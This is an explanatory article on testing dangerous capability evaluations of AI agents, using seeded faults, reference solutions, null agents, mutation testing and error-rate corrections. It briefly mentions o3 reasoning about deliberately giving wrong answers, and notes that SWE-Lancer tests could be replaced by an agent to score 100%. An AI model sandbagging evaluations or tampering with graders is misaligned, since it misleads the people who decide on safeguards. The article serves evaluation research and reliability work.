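# Seeded faults and known-answer controls as tests of dangerous capability evaluations

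## How a capability evaluation can miss a success

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and specialist firms run these tests, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Many of the tests involve agents, which are language models with software that lets them run commands, see the output and try again. The evaluator gives the agent a set of tasks and counts its successes.

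A low success count can mean that the agent is weak or that the test could not register a success. Evaluators can check by running the test on attempts whose correct verdict they already know. In these known-answer controls, a working solution should pass and a deliberately damaged copy should fail. Evaluators can also plant errors, called seeded faults, in a program, a tool or a whole task and see whether the scores respond as they should. This is an old idea in software engineering, where it is called mutation testing.

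### A flag on a test server

In a harmless cyber task, an evaluator might hide a line of random text on a test server and ask an agent to find it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes the competitions this format comes from, in which teams solve security puzzles to find "flags", hidden pieces of text that earn points when submitted.

The task is the written instruction. The environment is the server, including its files and the tools the agent can use. The grader is the program that compares the agent's answer with the true flag and records a pass or a fail. When answers vary too much to compare this way, evaluators often use a second AI model as a judge. A careful task author also supplies a reference solution, which is a series of steps that the author has seen lead to the flag. An agentic benchmark is a set of such tasks, each with its own scoring.

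*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is for people who build or use benchmarks and is based on two definitions. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve each task exactly when it has the capability the task targets, and outcome validity if the recorded result correctly indicates whether the agent succeeded. A failure of either kind can hide a capability or falsely suggest one. In a capture-the-flag task, a capable agent fails if the flag is missing from the server, and an incapable one succeeds if the flag is in a public folder. Both are failures of task validity. Outcome validity fails when the grader rejects the right flag or accepts a wrong one.

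Whatever the cause, a scoring error is either a missed success (false negative), in which the evaluation scores a correct solution as a failure, or a false pass (false positive), in which it scores a wrong or illegitimate attempt as a success. A false pass can occur without cheating. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional benchmark in which an agent has to find a flaw in a program. The agent writes a buggy testing program, which crashes. Because the grader checks only for a crash, the agent gets credit for a flaw in its own code. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a faulty scoring path can produce a misleading score even when the agent has no strategy for exploiting it.

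### What hangs on a low score

A missed success on an ordinary leaderboard lowers a model's rank, so its developer has good reason to complain. The developer has much less reason to look for the fault when the test is for dangerous capabilities, because a low score may be part of the case for releasing the model.

*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out that case, which it calls an inability argument. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, lists the ways the system could cause an unacceptable outcome. The team then designs proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans. If the system fails the tasks even after the developer has trained it on them, the developer concludes that it is too weak to be dangerous. The standard structure has a premise that the training reliably brings out whatever the system can do, but no separate premise about the grader or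 the environment. If no attempt could have passed, however good, then failing the task does not show that the system cannot do it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the same argument in its sketch of an early safety case, but warns that such a sketch might not be sufficient. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) covers the cyber version.

Under developers' own rules, a low score can be a reason not to add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how the industry body's member firms add safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. In 2025 OpenAI reviewed its evaluation results and placed its o3 and o4-mini models below its High threshold for cybersecurity. It later switched on the High safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, because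 it could not rule out that it had. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the same reason for tighter controls on a model called Astra, at the higher Critical level. These decisions depend on whether tests can rule out a capability, and a test that cannot register a success will appear to rule it out even when the model has it.

No one can still make an inability argument about the strongest models' cyber skills. Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic's Mythos completed every task in Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level flag-finding challenges, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places the released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level. An inability argument is still possible for weaker models and for the hardest tasks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes cyber results in its safety evidence. The model solved 9 of 14 easy challenges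 and roughly half of the medium ones, but not the one expert challenge. Because the expert-level result depends on a single task, it is evidence of inability only if that task would have recorded a correct solution.

Gekker and colleagues point out that the opposite error, reporting danger too readily, can restrict useful models for no reason, and that people may then distrust the evaluation when a real risk appears.

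### Following one correct attempt

Suppose that the agent on the test server works out the right steps to the flag. The attempt can still end as a failure.

The server may not be running, or may have changed since the author wrote the task. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points on the Chrome browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The tools can also be at fault. Transluce, a research laboratory, examined records of agents working on InterCode, a flag-finding benchmark, and found them calling software packages that weren't installed. Adding the packages raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 68.6% to 78%. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a later version of the test, includes extra packages that solvers commonly use.

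An answer can also be lost before it reaches the grader. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks made up of questions and answers rather than agent tasks. One benchmark stopped the model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6, which writes out its reasoning before answering, reached a line break while still reasoning, so the grader received nothing. Removing the cut-off, allowing room for the reasoning and stripping the reasoning out before grading raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points.

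An evaluation can also miss a success because the grader crashes or contains a bug. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a scoring bug in HCAST, a suite of tasks from the evaluator METR, that led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also reviews the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and reports errors or ambiguities in 25 of them, including a data-type error that made the grader mark correct actions as wrong. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average rate at which 13 agents solved a task in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

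A grader can run without errors and still reject correct answers because it is too strict. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of CORE-Bench, which underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% because its tolerances on numerical answers were too narrow. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports checks that required a particular spacing or order of fields that the instructions hadn't mentioned. In a random sample of 20 environments, 6 had either a wrong expected value or an ambiguous format. Such formatting checks are defective because the instructions omit the requirement. If the task states the format and the agent ignores it, Zhu and colleagues count the failure as real.

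In a table of scores, all of these look the same as an agent that had no idea what to do. Most failures are probably real, though. *ProbeAgent* classified 940 failures and judged 95.0% to be substantive and 3.1% to be artifacts of the harness, the software that runs the test. Nine environments that every agent had failed turned out to accept their reference solutions, so the agents didn't fail there because the tasks were impossible. Even 3.1%, about 29 failures, could matter a good deal if the evaluation recorded only a handful of successes, but hardly at all if it recorded a thousand.

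### Two error rates and one score

Medicine has dealt with the same problem for decades, since a screening test can overlook a disease or report one that is not there. Its two measures carry over directly. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the evaluation scores as successes. Specificity is the share of real failures that it scores as failures. If the true rate is the share of attempts that really succeed, then

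observed pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The left-hand product is the rate of real successes that the evaluation passes, and the right-hand product is the rate of false passes. With a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.95 and a true rate of 0.30, real successes contribute 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.240 and false passes contribute 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, so the observed rate is 0.275. This is close to the true rate only because the errors nearly cancel. In 1,000 attempts, the evaluation would miss 60 successes and grant 35 false passes.

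They cancel at some true rates and not at others:

| True rate | From real successes | From false passes | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.049 | 0.065 |
| 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| 0.30 | 0.240 | 0.035 | 0.275 |
| 0.90 | 0.720 | 0.005 | 0.725 |

The same evaluation would make a very weak agent look three times as capable as it is, and would miss almost a fifth of a strong agent's successes. In practice, false positives and false negatives do sometimes nearly cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes an AI judge that made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which together moved the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

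If both error rates are known, the relation can be solved for the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the result in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review it:

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.225 / 0.75 = 0.30, as it should. The formula needs both the sensitivity and the specificity. An evaluator who measured only the sensitivity and assumed perfect specificity would get 0.34, and one who measured only the specificity and assumed perfect sensitivity would get 0.24. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply the same formula to AI judges, with error rates estimated from a sample of human verdicts. *On the limits and opportunities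 of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Where the raw figure was around 20%, the correction moved it by less than a point, because at those two rates the false positives and false negatives cancel at almost exactly 20%.

The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the denominator is then zero. For example, if a cyber task's grader rejects everything, its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1. The observed pass rate is then 0 however capable the agent is, and no statistical correction can recover the true rate from it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

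A small sample of known cases can also make the corrected rate unreliable. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test gave a raw prevalence of 5.3% and a corrected one of 2.4%, but the specificity was estimated from only 32 people known to be negative, and the standard error was 3.7 points. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

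An average sensitivity also hides how missed successes are spread across tasks, which matters for safety. A sensitivity of 0.80 could mean that the evaluation misses one success in five on every task, or that it misses every success on one task in five, and those tasks might be the hardest ones. Edwards and colleagues require the error rates to apply to the cases under study, and a single average for a mixed set of tasks may not. A failed control is therefore often more useful as a sign that a particular task needs repair than as a number for the formula.

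### Which control measures which error

Edwards and colleagues estimate sensitivity by counting how many known positive cases the test detects, and specificity by counting how many known negative cases it clears. In an agent evaluation, known-correct solutions measure sensitivity. If the reference solution for the flag task fails, something between the server and the grader is losing successes. Damaged solutions, agents that do nothing and tasks with no legitimate solution measure specificity. They should all fail, so any pass is a false pass. An evaluation needs both kinds of control, because a grader that accepts everything has perfect sensitivity and one that rejects everything has perfect specificity.

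None of these checks shows whether the agent had enough help, time or incentive to do its best. Kirgis and colleagues cite cyber scores that kept rising as agents used more tokens (the small units of text that models process), up to 50 million. They also cite a model, o3, that reasoned about giving wrong answers on purpose.

Researchers also inject faults to see how well an agent copes when its environment malfunctions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) leaves each task's own grader unchanged and adds a second one that records how the agent handled the fault, for instance whether it repeated an action without checking if the earlier attempt had gone through. The fault is part of the challenge, and a failure counts against the agent. An evaluator who breaks a tool to test the evaluation is instead checking whether the results give any sign that the tool, rather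 than the agent, caused the failure.

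## Mutation testing and error seeding in software

Most programs come with a test suite, a collection of small checks that run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answer. If every check passes, either the program works or the checks are too weak to show that it doesn't. Researchers in the 1970s developed two ways to tell which is true, both based on planting faults in the program. Mutation testing makes small changes to the program, one at a time, and counts how many the tests detect. Error seeding hides a known number of mistakes among the real ones, and uses the share of planted mistakes that a tester finds to estimate how many real ones are left.

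### One change at a time

This five-line program returns the larger of two numbers:

```
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    else:
        return b
```

Suppose its suite has two tests, both of which pass. Test A expects `larger(7, 3)` to return 7, and test B expects `larger(4, 4)` to return 4.

In mutation testing, a tester copies the program and makes one change, such as replacing the `>` on line 2 with `<`. The changed copy is called a mutant, and this one returns the smaller number. The tester then runs both tests on it. Test A fails because the mutant returns 3 instead of 7. Test B still passes because its two numbers are equal, so returning either one gives the same result. A mutant that fails at least one test has been detected, or "killed", and one that passes every test is "live". The tester records the result, then repeats the process with a different change to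 the original program.

| Change | Test A | Test B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 2: `>` becomes `<` | fails | passes | killed |
| Line 3: `return a` becomes `return b` | fails | passes | killed |
| Line 5: `return b` becomes `return a` | passes | passes | live |
| Line 2: `>` becomes `>=` | passes | passes | live, but equivalent |

The change to line 5 is a real bug, since that mutant always returns the first number. The tests miss it, even though together they run every line of the program. A third test, checking that `larger(2, 9)` returns 9, would kill the mutant.

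No test could kill the `>=` mutant. It takes a different path from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then both programs return the same value. Because an equivalent mutant is still a correct program, the score leaves it out:

mutation score = killed / (total − equivalent)

With two tests the score is 2 / (4 − 1), or 67%, and the third test raises it to 100%. In a larger program someone has to work out which live mutants are equivalent, and no algorithm can do that in every case.

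*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, describes the same procedure for programs of realistic size. Testers choose mutation operators, which are rules such as "replace one comparison with another" or "delete a statement", and a tool applies them throughout the code. Mutants that don't compile, or that fail almost every test, are of little use because even a poor suite would catch them.

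The chapter's example is a program that converts the line endings in text files. One author used it regularly and believed it was correct. During work on the example, a mutant unexpectedly survived a test because the original program had a bug, and both versions gave the same wrong output on that input. Comparing a mutant with the original shows only whether they differ, so someone still has to check the original's output against the right answer.

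### Why small changes might be enough

Mutation testing uses small artificial faults, such as a flipped comparison, but many real bugs are bigger. It therefore depends on two assumptions about how the artificial faults relate to real ones.

The competent programmer hypothesis, as Budd, DeMillo and colleagues describe it in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, holds that when a competent programmer who understands the task well writes an incorrect program, it is still "close" to a correct one. If so, a test suite that can distinguish the correct program from all slightly different ones will catch most of the mistakes programmers make.

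For larger mistakes, mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, the observation by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that tests which uncover simple errors are in many cases also effective at uncovering much more complex ones. *Fault-Based Testing* gives a reason to expect this. A complex fault amounts to several small changes made together, so a test that detects one of them alone may also detect the whole fault, provided the other changes don't mask it. In the program above, for example, flipping the comparison and swapping the two return values are each bugs on their own, but together they cancel out and leave the program correct.

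According to the chapter, the method can guarantee finding faults only if both assumptions hold, but other ways of designing tests offer no guarantee at all. The chapter adds that planted faults can be useful even to someone who doesn't fully accept either assumption. For example, the live mutant on line 5 exposed a missing test, whether or not real programmers make that mistake.

### Estimating the errors that nobody has found

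Error seeding is a way to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills, who had proposed it in internal memos a few years earlier. The method comes from wildlife surveys. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, tag them, put them back and later check what share of a new catch has tags. In Mills's version, someone adds a known number of errors to a program and gives it to a tester who doesn't know which errors were planted.

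Let S be the number of seeded errors and s the number of those that the tester finds. Let N be the unknown number of native errors, the ones that were there already, and n the number of those that the tester finds. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the tester should find the same share of each, so n/N = s/S and

N = nS / s

Suppose someone seeds 20 errors in a program and the tester finds 15 of them, along with 30 native errors. The estimate is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40 native errors, of which about 10 are still in the program.

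The calculation divides what the tester found by the tester's success rate on known cases, here 15/20, or 75%. The Rogan-Gladen formula for correcting a pass rate reduces to the same division when specificity is perfect. Error seeding assumes perfect specificity, meaning that the tester never reports a bug that isn't there.

When the numbers are small, chance strongly affects the estimate. In one of the Air Force report's examples, a program has 80 native errors and 20 seeded ones, and the tester finds 25 errors in all. If 5 of the 25 are seeded, the estimate of native errors is 80, which is correct. If 6 are seeded, the estimate is 63, and if 4 are, it is 105.

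A larger sample would not help if the seeded errors were easier to find than the native ones. Suppose the tester in the earlier example found 75% of the seeded errors but only half of the native ones. The formula would still estimate 40 native errors, but the 30 found would be half of 60, leaving 30 undiscovered instead of 10. The formula can also overestimate the number of native errors, for instance if the seeded ones are in parts of the program where the tester rarely looks. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* concedes that equal difficulty "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland". Its two refined models sort errors by difficulty, but someone has to decide how difficult each error is.

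*Fault-Based Testing* advises against putting much confidence in such estimates, though it says they are better than a guess. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, describes a more modest use, measuring how well testing is going by the share of seeded faults found so far. The seeded faults must still resemble the real ones, but testers don't have to estimate how many bugs remain undiscovered.

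### What Google and Meta do with mutants

Mutation testing long required too much computation for most companies, because the tests must be run separately for every mutant. Google had about two billion lines of code by 2021. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) explains that Google made the method practical by giving up the mutation score, which would have taken too much computation and would not have helped programmers decide what to do next.

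Google uses individual mutants as suggestions instead. When a programmer submits a change for review, the system mutates only changed lines that at least one test already runs. Of its five mutation operators, three replace an arithmetic, logical or comparison operator, one inserts an operator such as "not", and one deletes a statement. The system makes at most one mutant per line, runs the tests, and shows the programmer and reviewers a selection of the surviving mutants.

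At first, developers judged 85% of the mutants they saw to be unhelpful. Tests could have killed many of these, but those tests would not have been worth writing. One mutant changes the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16. A test for that would fail whenever someone adjusted the number and never find a bug. Developers can mark each mutant "Please fix" or "Not useful", and Google used this feedback to write more than a hundred rules for code that the system should skip. Most of the gain came from skipping logging, timing and configuration settings.

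Petrović and colleagues measured the effect on a sample of 5,000 code changes. Mutating everything produced a median of 820 mutants per change. Allowing one per line cut this to 77, and the skipping rules cut it to 7. The share of mutants that developers judged useful rose over the years from 15% to 89%. The more recent figures are based on feedback on only about 67,000 of the 2.1 million mutants developers were shown, or 3%.

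Developers who saw mutants also wrote more tests. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, analysed almost 15 million mutants from six years of use, and compared the files involved with files whose developers saw only a report of which lines their tests ran. After developers saw mutants, the median change gained one block of new or edited test code before approval, compared with none after they saw only the line report. Existing tests killed more of the new mutants in files that had shown mutants more often in the past. Projects chose whether to use the system, so part of the difference may be that keener testers signed up. Petrović and colleagues checked and rejected several other explanations, such as larger code changes. They also looked back at 1,502 serious bugs, and found that for 70% of them the system would have shown a live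 mutant that the test written for the eventual fix killed.

*What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) describes a trial at Meta, then called Facebook, that also showed mutants in code review. By late 2024, Meta was using a language model to write them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, called ACH, which starts from a description of something engineers are worried about, such as an earlier bug that exposed private data. The model rewrites a section of code so that it contains a similar bug. The system keeps the mutants that compile and pass all the existing tests, because these are bugs the tests would have missed. It filters out those that appear to be equivalent, then prompts the model to write a new test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant.

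Meta ran ACH on 10,795 sections of code. ACH produced 9,095 mutants that passed the existing tests. Of these, 4,660 remained after the equivalence filter, and they led to 571 new tests. Nearly half of the new tests added no line coverage, so a team that judged tests by line coverage would have discarded them.

Engineers on Messenger and WhatsApp reviewed 191 of the generated tests and accepted 73%, though they rated only 36% as definitely or possibly relevant to privacy. They accepted many of the others because they covered an awkward special case or untested code. Acceptance was 90% at Messenger and 56% at WhatsApp, which Foster and colleagues think may reflect the two teams' different cultures. The overall rate therefore depends a good deal on who reviewed the tests. Engineers could choose whether to examine the mutants. Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance*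 (2025) remarks that people had long thought of mutation testing much more as a way to assess tests than as a way to create them.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of Meta's latest system for finding bugs in new code before it goes into use. The first treats a programmer's proposed change as a mutant and generates tests meant to pass on the old code and fail on the new. The second uses a model to infer what the programmer intended and what could go wrong, turns those risks into mutants, and runs the resulting tests on the proposed change. The second version found at least one failing test for 7.9% of changes, compared with 4.0% for the first.

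A test may fail because the new code has a bug, or only because the programmer meant to change what the program does. Becker and colleagues asked engineers about 41 failures, and the engineers confirmed 8 as bugs, 4 of which would have caused serious failures in use. The team regards false alarms as the main difficulty, although engineers said that dismissing one took only a few minutes.

### The grader in place of the test suite

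All of this applies to an AI benchmark if we treat the grader as the test suite and the agent's solution as the program being tested. The reference solution then corresponds to the original program, which is supposed to work.

| Software testing | AI benchmark |
|---|---|
| Original program | Reference solution |
| Test suite | Grader |
| Mutant | Near-miss, made by removing a step from the reference solution or altering a value |
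| Killed mutant | Near-miss that the grader rejects |
| Live mutant with a real fault | False pass |
| Equivalent mutant | Altered solution that still works and should pass |
| Mutation score | Specificity, measured on the near-misses tried |

The last row applies only if the seeded faults resemble the agent's own failures. A mutation score measures the grader's specificity on faults that somebody chose, and an agent's failures may look quite different. The competent programmer hypothesis is about people who understand the task and are trying to do it. An agent may instead do something nowhere near a correct solution, like the one in the fictional benchmark that got credit for crashing its own testing program. A grader that rejects every near-miss could still pass an attempt like that.

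Researchers can also mutate the agent and use tasks as the test suite. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, did this with ten systems whose agents share tools and hand work to one another. They made 1,084 mutants, for example by removing a hand-over or lifting a ban on using a tool. Because agents can behave differently between runs, they ran each test three times on both the original and the mutant and took the majority result. Test suites that checked whether tasks succeeded caught only about half of the permission violations, because an agent with a forbidden tool can still complete its task.

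### Rejecting bad work and accepting good work

The mutation score is a form of specificity. It measures whether a grader rejects bad work but not whether it accepts good work, so a grader that rejected everything would score 100%.

Software testers have some protection against this, because they start with a suite that passes on the original program. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) builds that condition into its scoring. It asks AI agents to write test suites for 165 open-source applications from written specifications alone. The validity score is the share of an agent's tests that pass on the correct program, and a separate mutation score is the share of planted faults that the tests catch. Tests that fail on the correct program don't count towards the mutation score, since a test that always fails would appear to catch every planted fault.

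Tests can be mostly valid and still miss many mutants. Claude Opus 5 had the best results, with 96.1% of its tests valid but only 55.5% of the mutants killed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal validity, at 94.3% and 94.4%, but Astra's tests killed 50.1% of the mutants and Sol's killed 37.7%. Even 96.1% validity would be a problem in a grader that requires every test to pass, because a single invalid test is enough to fail a correct solution.

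Passing the original is also a weak guarantee, because most tasks have many correct solutions and the original is only one. A test for `larger` could compare the program's text, character by character, with the five lines above. The original would pass and every faulty mutant would fail, so the mutation score would be 100%. But the test would also reject every correct program written differently, including the harmless `>=` mutant. Rejecting that mutant wouldn't affect the score, because the formula leaves out equivalent mutants.

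Real graders have milder versions of the same fault, such as CORE-Bench's narrow tolerances on numerical answers. Near-misses with slightly altered numbers would not have exposed that problem, because a grader with a narrower tolerance rejects more of them.

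## Reference solutions and agents that do nothing

The two simplest known-answer controls are the reference solution, which should pass, and an agent that does nothing, which should fail. Neither control requires a model.

### Running a known solution in Inspect Cyber

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber*, released in 2025, is a free software package for building cyber evaluations. Users describe each evaluation in two configuration files, one for the task and one for the machines it runs on. They can also define variants of a challenge, which might give the agent a different prompt or different files.

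A variant can hold the reference solution. The institute's *Configuration Validation*, part of the package's documentation, describes checking that a task is solvable as the most important step before a run. The task author writes a script that carries out the steps to reach the flag and adds a "solution" variant that copies the script onto the agent's machine. A function called `verify_solutions` then runs the script and puts the result through the scoring process. Any score below perfect suggests a setup error.

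Many cyber evaluations give the agent a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The institute reports that a change in Kali once made many of these evaluations impossible to solve. Developers who ran only models might have blamed the models for the failures. Regularly running the solution scripts would have revealed the break early enough to fix it.

A reference solution run starts the environment, executes the solution script inside it and scores the outcome without calling a model. It therefore doesn't test the prompt, the software that turns a model's output into commands, or the limits on how long an agent may work. A script that needed the packages missing from InterCode would have failed, revealing that they were missing. But the line-break cut-off that removed most of Qwen3.6's score would have gone unnoticed, because a script produces no model output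 to cut off. Evaluators can test more of these components by telling an agent to run the solution script, which the institute says is sometimes useful.

The institute also advises authors to keep scripts realistic and not to rely on privileged knowledge of the evaluation. For example, a script that just printed the flag would pass even with the test server switched off, so it would show that the grader recognises the flag but not that anyone could find it.

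Inspect Evals' *Cybench* applies this approach to 39 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, leaving one out for licensing reasons. An ordinary run uses the "hard" variant of each challenge. The documentation recommends running the solution variants with `verify_solutions` to check that the challenges are solvable. This runs the solution for each challenge "that has one", so a challenge without a solution variant would not be checked. Mythos has also solved every Cybench task, which is further evidence that they are solvable. But a past success by a model or a script shows only that the task worked on that day and on that system.

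A task that works on its developers' machines may fail on an evaluator's. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, in which an agent changes the code and hidden tests judge the result. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on the research group's own machines, for instance because a test needs network access. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran the reference scripts for TB-Science, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and only 40 of 70 got full marks in its environment. Anyone who downloads a benchmark therefore has to run the reference solutions again, even if its developers were careful. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can get research software running, did its own check by building a separate working installation for each of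 its 51 tasks and grading it on a fresh virtual machine, and all of them passed.

### What an idle agent can score

In the study behind the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues showed how much credit a benchmark can give an agent for doing nothing. They collected 17 agentic benchmarks that leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won academic awards, and chose ten with open-source code that covered a range of skills and grading methods. They scored each benchmark by the number of checklist items it satisfied, and ran experiments to confirm the problems they found and measure their effect. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

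One of the ten was τ-bench, in which an agent answers customers and can change a database of bookings or orders. Its designers deliberately made 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to look up the booking, apply the rule and refuse. The grader mainly checks the final state of the database, which should be unchanged for these tasks. An agent that stops immediately therefore passes them all and scores 38% on the airline section, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

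The grader judges the final state of the database correctly, but an agent that never read the request can produce the same state as one that knows the rules, so passing doesn't require the skill that the task is meant to test. Another of the study's trivial agents, which printed the entire database, scored slightly higher, at 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks, because some tasks also have the grader look for a piece of text in the reply.

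τ-bench came with a working reference solution, and its designers had checked by hand that the tasks were solvable, but neither had revealed any of this. Six of the ten benchmarks had a solution that could serve as an automatic check, but only GAIA, a test of general assistants, reported a result for anything like a trivial agent, a search engine. Zhang and colleagues found that 23 airline tasks in τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, still give full marks to a run in which nothing happens.

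An agent that does nothing fails a flag-finding task almost by definition, because it submits no flag. Running such an agent is a more informative control when the grader inspects the state of a system, as in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications.

Zhu and colleagues also showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. The tests weren't properly isolated, so the agent was able to replace them before the grader ran them. An agent that does nothing can't expose a flaw like this, because the flaw matters only when an agent interferes with the grading.

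### Twenty-eight defects in one set of graders

A benchmark can pass both controls and still contain many errors. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark ReviveBench. In ten of its tasks, an agent must get old or broken scientific software working again, and in thirteen it must build a program, such as a circuit simulator, from a written specification. The team calibrated the graders by running reference implementations through them. They also graded every task with no agent present, and all of these runs failed, as they should.

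The team nevertheless logged 28 grader defects while building and auditing the benchmark. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. The researchers at first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases. The counts cover only the defects one team found in its own graders, so they can't be turned into an error rate or compared with how often agents fail. They do suggest that researchers can easily mistake a grader's rejection of correct work for a weakness in the model, even when they are looking for grader faults.

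Some of the graders demanded more precision than the instructions allowed. Suppose the instructions tell the agent to use an approximation that is typically off by 2%, while the grader accepts errors of up to 1%. If the reference answers come from an exact formula, the reference solution passes easily and the tolerance looks generous, but agents that follow the instructions will usually fail.

Liu and colleagues use what they call an achievability probe to check whether the grader's tolerances can be met. They solve each case with the method the specification tells the agent to use, record the resulting error, and compare it with the tolerance. When they first ran the probe, they found four tolerances that the prescribed methods couldn't meet. They deleted one case because they couldn't show that its threshold was reachable.

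Calibration also can't catch wrong answers from the reference program if that program generated the expected answers, because the grader is then comparing the program's output with itself. In one task, which simulated an industrial controller, the reference program's output contradicted a worked example in the specification. The team noticed the error only when three models produced logs that were byte-for-byte identical to one another and one step ahead of the reference. Its remedy is to work out some expected answers by hand.

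Agreement between models exposed other faults. Three models gave identical figures for a foreign-currency calculation, and the reference included a scale factor that the specification didn't define. But models can agree and still be wrong, or be answering a slightly different question. In one case, four solutions gave the same area for a shape whose edges crossed, but the reference's different answer was right. The program that generated the answers had repaired the shape before measuring it, and the grading code had not. Liu and colleagues therefore treat agreement as a reason to investigate the benchmark, without assuming that the models are correct.

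Two defects let bad work through. First, three of the pass criteria required success on only 90% of cases, even though a single failure proved that the program was faulty, so a circuit design tool with 12 correct designs out of 13 got full marks. Second, a 134-line program that did no simulation passed every check in a fluid-dynamics task, partly because the grader relied on a figure that the program reported about itself. The researchers withdrew their earlier claim that scores on this task showed real skill at writing simulators. The run with no agent had failed this task, as it had all the others, but that showed only that the task required some work and couldn't show whether the work had to include a simulation.

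### When every attempt fails

Evaluators sometimes suspect that a task is broken simply because no agent ever solves it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) advises this, saying that for the most capable models, a 0% pass rate over many trials is "most often a signal of a broken task, not an incapable agent". El Filali and Bedar (2026) repeat the warning in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, citing Anthropic.

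Anthropic gives no figures to support "most often", and its advice is for teams developing products. It suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on failures the team has already seen, and an unbroken run of failures would be surprising in such a set. A dangerous capability evaluation, however, may include tasks precisely because its designers think current models can't do them. El Filali and Bedar also report advice from Ofir Press, a creator of SWE-bench, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. Press suggests questions so hard that models could improve threefold and still score zero. Anyone who follows that advice will see many zeros from tasks that work properly.

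The evidence is mixed. The nine environments in *ProbeAgent* that no agent solved were at least solvable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a larger audit. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. That supports treating repeated failure as a warning, but the reviewers found no serious flaw in the other 56 or so tasks. The audit isn't an exact test of Anthropic's rule, because o3 had solved some of these tasks some of the time.

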